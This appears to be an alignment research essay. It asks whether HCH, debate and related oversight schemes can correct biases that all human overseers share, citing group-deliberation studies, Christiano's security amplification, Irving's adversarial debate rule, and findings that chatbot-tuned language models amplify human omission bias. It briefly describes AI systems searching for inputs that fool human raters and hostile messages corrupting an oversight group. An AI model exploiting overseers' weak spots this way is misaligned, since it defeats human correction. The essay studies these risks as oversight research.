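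The bias can still return at the top, where Hugh may find $200 billion absurd and cut it to $2 billion. The cut may be justified if the country doesn't have the money or could save more people by spending it elsewhere, and he can ask further copies about both. But if he cuts the figure only because it feels too big, he has brought scope neglect back. A copy could point out that he is now paying $10,000 per life, and ask whether he would let someone die to save $10,001.

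Splitting also makes the answer depend heavily on the value of one life. If the first copy had said $500,000, the larger programme's budget would have fallen by $100 billion. Replacing the bias with this estimate is an improvement only if Hugh can make the estimate carefully.

The closest test with real people comes from a fundraising technique called unit asking, in which donors first say how much they would give to help one person and then how much they would give to help a group. In the original experiment, published by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in 2013, people gave about $15 if asked about one child and $18 if asked about twenty, and unit asking raised donations for the twenty. Data Colada, a blog that examines psychology research, repeated the experiment twice and found smaller effects of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original.

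Donations can grow without becoming proportional to need. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* tested the technique and a longer version that asks about a series of growing groups, and did not find consistent evidence that either makes people more sensitive to scope. This weakens the idea that asking about one person first is enough. But each donor named a sum for one child and then chose a total by feel, without having to multiply, whereas HCH can give the multiplication to a copy who does nothing else. The experiments suggest that the arithmetic matters more than the order of the questions.

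Splitting works less well on Hugh's discount for distant suffering. In the waste store example he split the question, but the whole bias went into one copy's answer about the date. He could avoid this by hiding the date, so that every copy values the illness as though it were happening now, and then adjusting only for specific reasons such as better medicine. But he would hide the date only if he already thought it irrelevant. Splitting to correct scope neglect also depends on a prior belief, because multiplying assumes that lives add up. People who deny this will think the split assumes its conclusion, but most people accept on reflection that lives add up and merely fail to apply the principle.

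### Comparisons, calculations and opposing arguments

Copies have an advantage over different people in detecting a bias. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) describes three ways to show that people are biased. An experimenter can compare their judgments with a known standard, show that they use information they should ignore, or show that they ignore information they should use. For instance, a defendant's looks shouldn't affect a verdict. To test whether they do, an experimenter shows some jurors an attractive defendant and others an unattractive one, and compares the verdicts.

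Jurors differ in many other ways, so the experimenter needs more than 500 of them to reliably detect a 12-point difference in conviction rates. Two identical copies of Hugh are enough. If one Hugh thinks an attractive defendant is 60% likely to be guilty and another Hugh, given the same evidence, puts an unattractive one at 70%, the defendants' looks must account for the difference. A tree could test Hugh this way for thousands of irrelevant details, and neither copy would need to notice his own bias. It could also test him by telling one copy that the waste store will leak in 30 years and another that it will leak in 300.

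These comparisons show only that a detail affects Hugh, and someone still has to decide whether it should. Kerr and colleagues likewise say that research on bias needs a standard of unbiased judgment, drawn from logic, probability theory or convention. The law provides a standard for whether a defendant's looks should affect a judgment, but it is less clear what provides one for judgments about distant suffering.

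Calculation can correct a shared error when mathematics determines the right answer. Suppose the waste store leaks in one week out of 1,000. An alarm detects 99% of leaks but goes off in 5% of weeks without one. When it sounds, many people would feel almost sure there was a leak, because they neglect how rare leaks are. Irving and Askell note that putting questions in terms of frequencies may reduce such biases. In 100,000 weeks there are 100 leaks, which set off the alarm 99 times. The other 99,900 weeks produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of alarms (99 of 5,094) are real. A copy of Hugh who does this calculation gets the right answer even if his intuition never changes.

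Hugh can also assign copies to argue against his first answer. Irving and Askell favour debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They suggest testing it on a known bias in hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names, and found that the names affected the chance of a reply. In a debate, someone who wanted to reject a candidate because of a name would have to say so, and at least some judges might reject that argument as plainly racist.

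An unstated bias may thus lose its influence once somebody has to defend it in writing. To defend the discount, a copy of Hugh would have to write that a child's pain counts for a fifth as much because the child will be born later. The Hugh who reads this might be embarrassed, or he might think it sensible.

Opposing advocates can't correct a mistake that neither of them knows about. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the expert who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. Two copies of Hugh would be good at guessing how a third had misread something, but they might easily have misread it the same way.

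### The Overseer's Manual

All these techniques require the person at each node to think of using them. William Saunders, an alignment researcher, described a version of HCH that removes this requirement. In his version, a research team led by Alice writes a manual on how to break questions down and answer them safely. Bob, the person at each node, studies the manual and follows its rules. The team has run many experiments on people like Bob, so it knows roughly how he will behave with the manual, and it monitors the quality of his work.

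Saunders contrasted this with two other pictures of HCH. In one, Bob is an ordinary online worker who gets a question, thinks briefly and passes on some subquestions. Saunders thought that Bob's good intentions weren't enough to make such a system safe as it grew. At the opposite extreme, Alice's team writes out 100 million possible questions in advance, each with its subquestions and a simple program for combining the answers, so Bob is unnecessary. The manual is a compromise that compresses a table too long to write.

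A manual could tell Bob to multiply whenever a question involves a number of victims, to restate probabilities as frequencies, and to have a copy argue the opposite case before he gives a moral verdict. Bob would then avoid scope neglect even if he had never heard of it. Kerr and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They argue that discussion should make a group more likely to use a piece of information properly if most members know and accept the right way to use it, so teaching people the principles of good judgment is especially valuable for groups.

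Wei Dai pointed out that HCH was appealing partly because an AI could learn to reason in ways people endorse without researchers first having to find and solve every important problem of reasoning. But if Bob only applies the manual, safety again depends on what the researchers foresaw. Saunders partly agreed, but thought that Bob would still add something. For example, Bob could notice a typing error in a question and answer what the writer meant, whereas a lookup table would fail.

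Like the common manual for a mixed pool, this one can spread its authors' mistakes to every node. But Alice's team can spend years on a rule that Bob applies in a minute, and a few outsiders could criticise a manual much more easily than they could staff a billion nodes.

### Judges who correct a bias and judges who defend it

Irving and Askell suggest that a biased judge could reach an unbiased verdict if they are willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could instead become more biased, because debaters who want to win would learn to confirm it. Debate would then amplify whichever tendency the judge started with, so it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

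The same reasoning applies to HCH. Suppose Hugh's bias starts at 10 points, and each level of the tree reconsiders the answer from the level below. If reconsidering reduces the bias by a fifth each time, about 1 point remains after ten levels. If it increases the bias by a fifth each time, the result is about 62 points. Copies of Hugh all have the same tendency, so a deep tree of Hughs ends up with either very little bias or a lot. If the levels alternated between people who reduce the bias and people who increase it, the bias would finish at about 8 points.

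This could be an argument for copying. If only one person in a hundred is above the threshold, most people in a mixed pool would make the bias worse, whereas a tree of copies needs only one good template. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", similar to the amateur forecasters who consistently outperformed their peers and many professionals. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more, which suggests that good judgment is partly a skill.

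Superjudges are easier to find for questions with known answers, such as forecasts, than for the moral questions where shared faults matter most. Irving and Askell leave open whether skill in judging transfers from one subject to another. They also call the threshold only an intuition. It might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many, and there may be a wide middle range where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails.

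*People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people can recognize a bias in their own reasoning and still condone it when it is morally motivated. This is an important exception to the assumption, made by many psychologists, that people want to be objective and so keep only the biases they haven't noticed. The study asked 347 Americans about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". Participants rated their evidence for each claim, said whether they believed it, and judged whether believing it would make them better or more helpful people.

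When participants thought the evidence didn't favour a claim, they still believed it 17% of the time. For the fifth of beliefs they rated most morally valuable, the figure was 43%, and they generally felt justified in holding them. Beliefs that would make life easier or make the believer more popular showed no such pattern once the researchers controlled for moral value.

In another experiment, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that white customers tipped more than others and the other found no difference. Participants who read that there was a racial difference rated that study's quality at 3.49 out of 7, while those who read only about its methods and aims rated it 3.84. Learning the other study's result barely changed its rating. The participants who marked down the unwelcome study also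 reported that concern about disrespect had influenced them more, so they had some insight into their own bias. Across all the groups, 74% said that this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

Showing people a bias of this kind is therefore not enough to remove it. A tree of Hughs might discover that Hugh discounts distant suffering out of loyalty to his family and community, and report this to the Hugh at the top, who turns out to be proud of it. Cusimano and Lombrozo studied beliefs about facts, and they didn't give participants days to reflect or a skilled opponent to argue with, so the result may not carry over fully to HCH. But it suggests that the mechanisms above will work better on errors people regret, such as neglecting a base rate, than on biases they consider virtuous.

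### What happens when groups discuss a problem

Experiments on group discussion test some of these ideas, though they all used different people rather than copies. The most encouraging results come from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

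David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to 143 undergraduates in 1998. It was solved by 9% of those who worked alone and 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, only about 40% of such groups would be expected to include one of them. Many groups must therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. Groups raised the success rate from 9% to 50% in a study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, and from 20% to 63% in one by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

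Deliberation should be able to remove shared errors like the one in the card puzzle. Nearly everyone makes it, but once somebody mentions that there could be a vowel behind the 7, the others can see that this matters. A tree of Hughs could correct the error by asking a separate copy about each of the four cards whether anything on the back could break the rule. The copy who gets the 7 isn't distracted by the 4 and would probably answer correctly.

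Differences between people may still help. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online discussions of the same task and found that groups with more cognitive diversity tended to be more successful. Their measures included the size of the group and the number of different answers its members started with. Copies of Hugh could supply some of this variety if each approached the puzzle differently, but they would start from fewer ideas than strangers would.

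Results for other biases are much more mixed. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups, covering 15 biases. Based on their summary:

| Effect of group discussion | Number of biases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the bias | 5 | Overestimating how predictable an event was; blaming people's character for what their situation made them do |
| Increased the bias | 3 | Spending more on a failing project because of money already spent |
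| Mixed results | 7 | Neglecting base rates; overconfidence |

Seven of the 15 biases had only one study each, and the authors marked two of the results in the first two rows as doubtful. An increase was the most common result when counted by study, but no pattern dominated.

Kerr and colleagues explain the variety by how groups turn their members' opinions into a decision. On questions where nobody can prove an answer, the majority tends to win, which magnifies a common bias. When the right answer is easy to demonstrate, one member who has it can persuade the rest. For groups of five, the two processes give very different results:

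| Individuals who make the error | Groups that err if the majority wins | Groups that err if one correct member persuades the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

Studies of a common error in probability fit the middle column. People often judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Groups made this mistake more often than individuals when most individuals made it, and less often when most didn't. The middle column also fits a mock-jury experiment in which the defendant's looks changed the share of individual jurors who voted to convict by 12 percentage points, and the share of four-person juries that convicted by 18.

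The last column gives reason for hope about HCH, but it depends on someone having the right answer to begin with. If every copy of Hugh makes the error when asked directly, there is nobody to persuade the others. The tree has to produce the correct argument by asking a different question, as with the four cards. An experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe suggests that a written argument, which copies of Hugh can read, can then be enough to correct the error. Individuals who were judging why someone had behaved in a certain way ignored how many other people had done the same. Groups took this into account, and so did people who only read a transcript of another group's discussion or a list of arguments that individuals had written.

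However, an argument can persuade everyone and still be wrong. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble of equal value, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss, so their choice depends on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In a study of groups of three, a lone member who wanted the sure gain won over the other two in five groups out of six. When the outcomes were described as losses, a lone member who wanted the gamble did so in six groups out of eight. The groups were much more biased than individuals. Their members seem to have recognised the biased argument as obviously correct, just as they might recognise the answer to the card puzzle.

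These numbers are tiny, and the pattern disappeared when the groups talked through computers. HCH also runs on written messages, so it might escape this problem. But the study shows why letting the best argument win doesn't guarantee that a group will correct a shared bias, since people judge arguments with the same minds that produced the bias. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports that on some probability problems, individuals became less accurate as they received more information. Majority voting worked well on certain problems but did not reduce the bias on the hardest ones.

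### Discussion among people who already agree

A tree of Hughs is about as like-minded as a group can be. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group included people from only one city, so its members were like-minded too, though less so than Hughs. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

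A group that becomes more extreme may be moving towards the truth. But the two cities moved in opposite directions, so if these questions have right answers, discussion took at least one city further from the right answer on each issue. The members of each group heard mostly arguments they already favoured, and copies of Hugh would too, unless someone assigned them to argue the other side.

Other kinds of discussion don't have this effect. In a Deliberative Poll, a varied sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials and discusses them in small groups with a moderator. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 such polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs, and found no routine or strong tendency towards extremes. If anything, people became slightly more moderate. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report a similar event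 with more than 500 American voters. Supporters of the two parties moved closer on policy and felt less hostile towards each other.

Deliberative Polls differ from the Colorado experiment in both the mixture of people and the format, so it is hard to know which produced the better results. A manual could give a tree of Hughs the same benefit if it came mostly from the briefings and moderators, but not if it came from the presence of people who disagreed. An experiment that gave like-minded groups the full Deliberative Poll format would help to settle this, and would be more useful for HCH than either existing design.

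### When research strengthens a wrong belief

Deliberation often begins with an answer that someone has already proposed. A copy of Hugh who checks another copy's work knows what the other concluded and has good reason to trust him. Recchia and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which people checked answers from an AI system they knew was usually right.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was. They estimated again after reading an answer from GPT-4, a language model that was right on 75% of these questions, and a third time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also got six suggestions from the model about what to look into.

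Research made people more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Participants with the suggestions got 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for those without. Accepting all of the model's answers would have scored 75%.

Participants' explanations show how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as evidence that the model was right. But the subjects were difficult, and a layperson with 20 minutes could easily miss the relevant fact. Experts also judged that, on questions the model got wrong, only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Any manual that tells people how to check an answer could have the same weakness if its writers don't know where the errors are.

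In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 participants discussed questions with a weaker model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only talked with the model got 69% right. Those who also read its arguments for each of the two answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Reading both arguments may have helped a little, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

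Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on laypeople, and they say the results tell us little about stronger methods such as a full debate. HCH could also avoid part of the problem by asking some copies to research a question without telling them the proposed answer. Still, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that more thinking always brings people closer to the truth. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether extra time or computing power helps or harms when the judge starts out wrong. The case for relying on one template depends on the answer, which nobody knows for shared moral faults.

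### Knowing which check to ask for

Even if every check works, somebody has to request it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that no amount of delegation can overcome this limit. If Hugh can't tell real expertise from an impressive imitation in some field, he probably can't tell who can judge the experts either, and asking more copies only repeats the problem. If Hugh's question doesn't express what he wants to know, nobody further down can find out what he meant, because only he knows.

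When someone raises a problem with HCH, its defenders often reply that the people in the tree can deal with it by multiplying, asking for a second opinion, or looking for misunderstandings. Wentworth thinks these replies add up to a long, unwritten list of things the people must remember to do, and that anyone who relies on HCH should write the list first. Hugh could ask his copies what should be on it, but then they need to know what to ask, and so do the copies they consult. Watching the tree at work won't reveal an omission either, because if nobody knows that a question is missing, the work looks well done.

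One critic of this argument answered that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort catching its own mistakes. Instead of splitting a hard question himself, Hugh could pass it on unchanged to something like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches and others criticising their work. The critic also thought it unreasonable to demand the full list in advance, since people are put in the system because nobody can write one. However, the critic was imagining a hand-picked team at each node rather than a single Hugh, and didn't claim to know that even such a team would remember everything.

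Wentworth's objection has a fairly good answer for biases that psychologists have already identified, such as scope neglect and base-rate neglect, because Alice can put them in the manual. How these biases were discovered also gives some reason for optimism. The psychologists presumably had the same biases, but they noticed that something was wrong by comparing people's answers with the rules of probability or with answers to a slightly different question. Hugh could make such comparisons on his own.

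There are fewer rules to check moral faults against. If a copy of Hugh notices that he values 200,000 lives hardly more than 2,000, he can see that this conflicts with his belief that lives count equally. But his tendency to give less weight to distant suffering may not conflict with anything else he believes, in which case searching for contradictions would not reveal it.

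## The case for designing around systematic error

An engineer who expects one cable in a hundred to be defective, but can't tell which, can still build a bridge that stays up when a few cables snap. Some alignment researchers hope to treat human judgment the same way. Hugh and his copies may never discover that his discount on distant suffering is a mistake, but this won't matter if someone can design a procedure whose answers don't depend on the discount.

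### Security amplification

Christiano's reliability amplification combines several unreliable agents to deal with occasional, random failures. In October 2016 he also described security amplification, which deals with particular inputs on which an agent fails nearly every time. He thought people have many such weak spots, which trickery, threats or strangeness can trigger. If one sentence makes Hugh lose his judgment, every copy of him who reads it will too, so asking again or taking a majority vote will produce the same bad answer.

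Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input. Making bad inputs rare gives little protection, because a determined opponent, or an AI system searching for whatever people rate most highly, may find exactly those inputs. The aim is to build a group of copies of Hugh that is harder to fool than Hugh alone, then repeat the process with that group. This has to work even if the group never discovers the weak spot, since the opponent may be cleverer than the whole group.

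Suppose Hugh fails whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under a method Christiano called meta-execution, no copy of Hugh reads the whole message. One copy learns only that the message is a sentence made of certain words. A different copy sees each word and can answer questions about it. Together they work out that the sentence means somebody is not playing a card game. In *Universality and security amplification*, a follow-up, Christiano hopes to answer a question without any individual having to consider anything as complex as the question.

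The copies also choose their wording at random, so an opponent can't be sure what any of them will read. This can turn a shared failure into scattered ones, which voting can remove. If seven copies read the phrase, all seven fail. If each works from a randomly reworded message and has an independent 5% chance of reading the phrase, a majority fails only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Christiano suggested similar treatment for gut feelings that nobody can break into smaller parts. The group could put a case to Hugh many times with the details changed, look for reasons to distrust his reaction, and count the reaction as one piece of evidence. If a feeling passed these tests, Christiano wasn't sure on what grounds anyone could call it a weakness. Hugh's discount might well pass them, because he would feel the same about distant floods and famines as about distant radiation.

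The method also needs a person who already does well on almost all inputs. Christiano was prepared to give up on an agent that failed on a phrase as common as "one more". Hugh's discount is closer to this case, since any question with a distant date can trigger it. Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own. One critic had argued that a group of this kind can carry out any computation a computer can, so a hostile message could corrupt the group as a whole without corrupting any single member.

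### Letting an opponent overwrite some answers

Geoffrey Irving's 2025 proposal, published by UK AISI, assumes that people are wrong on a small fraction of questions and that we don't know which ones. It changes the rules of debate to allow for these errors instead of trying to make people harder to fool.

Irving starts with a tree much like HCH, in which humans answer the questions at the bottom. The tree would reach a safe answer if the humans were always right, or perhaps if they erred only at random. It is too big to run in full, so two AI systems debate what its answer would be, which lets the judge skip most of the steps.

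Let H be the human oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

In the debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob gets an extra power with two parts:

- **Rewriting:** Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
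- **A limit:** the rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that relies on human mistakes. The mistakes together fit within the fraction ε, so Bob can mark exactly those questions, write in the correct answers and defeat her. But if Alice defends a true claim, Bob can also mark questions that people answered correctly and write in false answers. Irving's result is that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument for her claim that survives an ε-fraction of errors. Irving is less sure what happens with real debaters because, for example, Bob might not be clever enough to find the mistakes.

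Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's argument is a chain of five answers that all have to be right, Bob wins by rewriting one. If she instead relies on the majority of answers to 21 separate questions, all of which people answer in her favour, Bob can reverse only ten and she wins by 11 to 10. With 20 questions, he could force a tie.

Bob can also mark a whole topic. If questions about the distant future make up less than 1% of the total, he can overrule everything people say about it. The shared discount then can't secure a win for Alice, even if everyone has it. Unlike voting, the rule gives protection that depends on how many questions a bias affects rather than how many people have it.

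| Who has the bias, and where | Vote among many people | Irving's rule with ε at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A few people, on many questions | Corrects it | Can fail if the judge is one of them |
| Nearly everyone, on less than 1% of questions | Keeps it | Stops it from winning the debate for a false claim |
| Nearly everyone, on more than 1% of questions | Keeps it | Can fail, because Bob can't mark them all |

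A broad bias, such as favouritism towards one's own group, might affect one question in ten. Raising ε to 10% would cover it, but Bob could then mark 100 of the 1,000 questions, and Alice would need 201 unanimous answers instead of 21. Protecting against broad biases would therefore prevent Alice from reaching a great many true conclusions.

The rule is also hard to put into practice, because Bob has to commit to his marks and a complete list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the humans, Cliff decides whether to reject their answer, then returns to his frozen state so that he can't adapt his decisions as the debate goes on. To check that he keeps to the limit, a tester shows him questions drawn from μ. With a limit of 1% and 10,000 test questions,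 he should reject no more than about 100. But Cliff would need to think through a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

### Steering towards the questions people get wrong

An error rate of 1% means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the questions that trained debaters put to the human judge. The two can differ greatly because debaters learn to ask whatever helps them win.

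Suppose people get 99% of natural questions right, and an ordinary debate, without Bob's extra power, puts ten questions to them. If these are typical questions, all ten answers will be right about 90% of the time (0.99^10). But suppose Alice learned in training that people go wrong on questions about remote dates and huge numbers, and she steers the debate so that each question has a 60% chance of being one that people get wrong. The chance of ten right answers drops to 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000, though people are no worse at answering than before.

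Bob can prevent this if his limit refers to the natural distribution. The bad questions are still only 1% of natural questions, however often Alice asks them, so he can mark them all. But he can also mark almost any unusual topic. People rarely face questions about minds that can be copied, so Bob could overrule every human answer on the subject, and Alice could prove nothing that depends on those answers. If his limit referred to the debaters' own questions, it would have to be 60% to cover the errors, and Alice could prove hardly any true claims.

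Developers can watch trained debaters to learn which questions they ask, but may not know the natural distribution of questions. Irving has said he wants debates to report uncertainty when their questions drift too far from those people usually answer correctly.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the most important questions have no known answers to check people's responses against.

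Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on expert teams with plenty of time, and that this would tell them something about how often people are ordinarily wrong. Alternatively, they could raise ε until their AI systems stop making progress on some useful task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

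Neither reply handles species-wide bias well. Suppose quick answers differ from an expert team's on 3% of questions, with the experts right each time, and everyone makes the same mistake on another 2%. The quick answers' true error rate is 5%, but comparing them with the experts' answers reveals only 3%. Setting ε by its cost gives developers the protection they can afford, which may be less than they need.

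Dai also asked which questions have arguments that can survive Bob's rewriting. He offered an analogy with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose the humans could answer this correctly for every program, and Alice wants to establish that one particular program stops. The answers relevant to her program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can rewrite them all. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result herself. In that exchange, Irving replied only about the choice of ε.

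Moral questions may be less isolated than computer programs. If Alice wants to show that harm in 300 years counts in full, Bob can mark every question about the distant future. But she could point out that people think a stranger's pain matters equally in the next street and on another continent, or that a builder who hides a crack in a school roof does the same wrong whether the roof falls in one year or in twenty. Bob would have to mark these questions too, and there might be too many for him to mark. So a claim linked to hundreds of everyday judgments might survive, but a claim about copied minds probably wouldn't, because it has few such links.

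Another reader thought a single fraction was too simple to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation in particular pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction.

In a related discussion, Irving said that when a debate can't settle a question, it may still show that it can't. He compared this with Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before relativity or quantum theory replaced it. People could likewise use an imperfect moral theory where it has worked and decline to answer elsewhere. Dai replied that nobody can formally describe where our philosophical theories are right, and that an AI system that answered physics questions using only Newton's laws could fail disastrously, especially against an adversary. Irving agreed that his approach works only if people don't suffer for leaving such questions open. Doing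 nothing for 300 years is also a decision, so the country with the waste store can't leave its question open for long.

### Asking people to predict each other

Irving's rule discards human answers that might be wrong. Other methods ask the same people a different question to try to get a better answer.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, presumably because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. Those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no, so giving more weight to confident votes didn't help.

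The researchers therefore also asked everyone to predict how others would vote. Those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. So "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The method chooses this "surprisingly popular" answer, even if most people voted against it.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works with a model of two possible worlds. In the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people vote yes. In an imaginary world where it is the capital, 90% do. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall in between. If both worlds seem equally likely at the start, yes voters predict 78% and no voters 66%, which averages 73% across the crowd. Only 60% vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

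Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The artwork questions are the closest match to a shared bias, because both professionals and laypeople leaned towards low prices, knowing that expensive works are rare. Shown a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

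This could help a mixed pool correct faults that a knowledgeable minority can see. Suppose 10% of people think distant pain counts in full, and everyone expects the figure to be 3%. The minority view would win because it is more common than expected, though it would lose an ordinary vote. If nobody has noticed the fault, however, nobody dissents, and the method can't help. A tree of Hughs has the same problem. Prelec and colleagues say that the evidence available to respondents always limits the method.

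The method also relies on the truth having some influence on how people vote. In the model, fewer people say yes in the world where yes is wrong than in the world where it is right. If Hugh's species would discount distant suffering equally whether or not it mattered less, their votes would give no evidence about whether it does. The method could even promote a prejudice. Suppose 30% of people privately think that foreigners' pain counts for less, but shame keeps them so quiet that everyone expects the figure to be 10%. Their answer would then be surprisingly popular, and the method would select it.

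### Changing the form of the question

A change in wording can sometimes remove a shared bias without help from a minority. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a season-long experiment in which American football fans bet more than $20,000 against point spreads. A point spread is a handicap on the stronger team. If the spread is ten points, a bet on the favourite wins only if that team wins by more than ten.

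The researchers used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet. Fans still bet on favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage. They did not learn from experience, and their bias grew over the season. The researchers think fans credited their intuition when it succeeded and found other explanations when it failed.

When fans instead estimated how many points a team would win by, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Suppose the favourite is likely to win by seven points and the spread is ten. Someone choosing a side may think mainly about which team is better and pick the favourite, while someone estimating the margin will say about seven, which is less than the spread, so the underdog is the better bet.

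This is encouraging for HCH. The improvement came from how the question was asked rather than from the members of the crowd, so copies of Hugh could benefit too, as they do when they split a question to avoid scope neglect.

But the researchers knew which form was better because the games had results. A moral question has no such result, so if Hugh gets different answers from two forms of it, he still has to decide which answer to trust.

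### Would AI members make different mistakes?

All human members of a pool have human brains, so an obvious way to break the correlation is to add members that don't. How much this helps depends on the errors that the AI members share with one another. Take the earlier example, where humans had a shared bias of 3 points, and suppose that AI systems now supply half the answers. With enough members, only the shared errors remain:

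| Shared bias of the AI members | Bias of the combined average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 points, equally likely to be in either direction | 0 or 3 | 4.5 on average |
| 3 points in the same direction as humans | 3 | 9 |
| 5 points in the same direction as humans | 4 | 16 |

AI members can therefore help even if they are as biased as people, as long as their biases are unrelated to human ones, but they do harm if they exaggerate a human bias.

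In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this kind of exaggeration when they tested four language models, all now old, for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal harm caused by action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in some dilemmas, people chose the option that helped others about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

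The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

To find the cause, the researchers compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version Meta had adapted for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text didn't show them, and neither did one with further training on data from psychology experiments. In this case, the biases apparently came from training the model to behave as people think a chatbot should, since learning from human writing alone didn't produce them. This is only one family of models, but the result fits the earlier argument that a system trained to win human approval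 can pick up and magnify whatever its raters have in common.

Later results are more varied. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it in great pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend will act only if the driver asks, and in the other the friend will act unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you ask?" and "Will you object?" has no consistent view about the deer and simply prefers to do nothing.

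The models did this in between 6% and 55% of pairs. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. In each of three model families, the larger model did it less often, and in the Llama family the rate fell from 49% to 11%. But the model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made the opposite error in 23% of pairs, choosing to intervene both times.

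Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the instructions, with results relevant to anyone writing a manual for HCH. Asking models to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle and then apply it, reduced the bias on average. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made the bias worse, as did asking them to imagine the reverse situation. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has already answered "no" uses its further reasoning to defend that answer. The two instructions that reduced the bias also led to somewhat more cases where models intervened both times, so they replaced part of the bias with its opposite.

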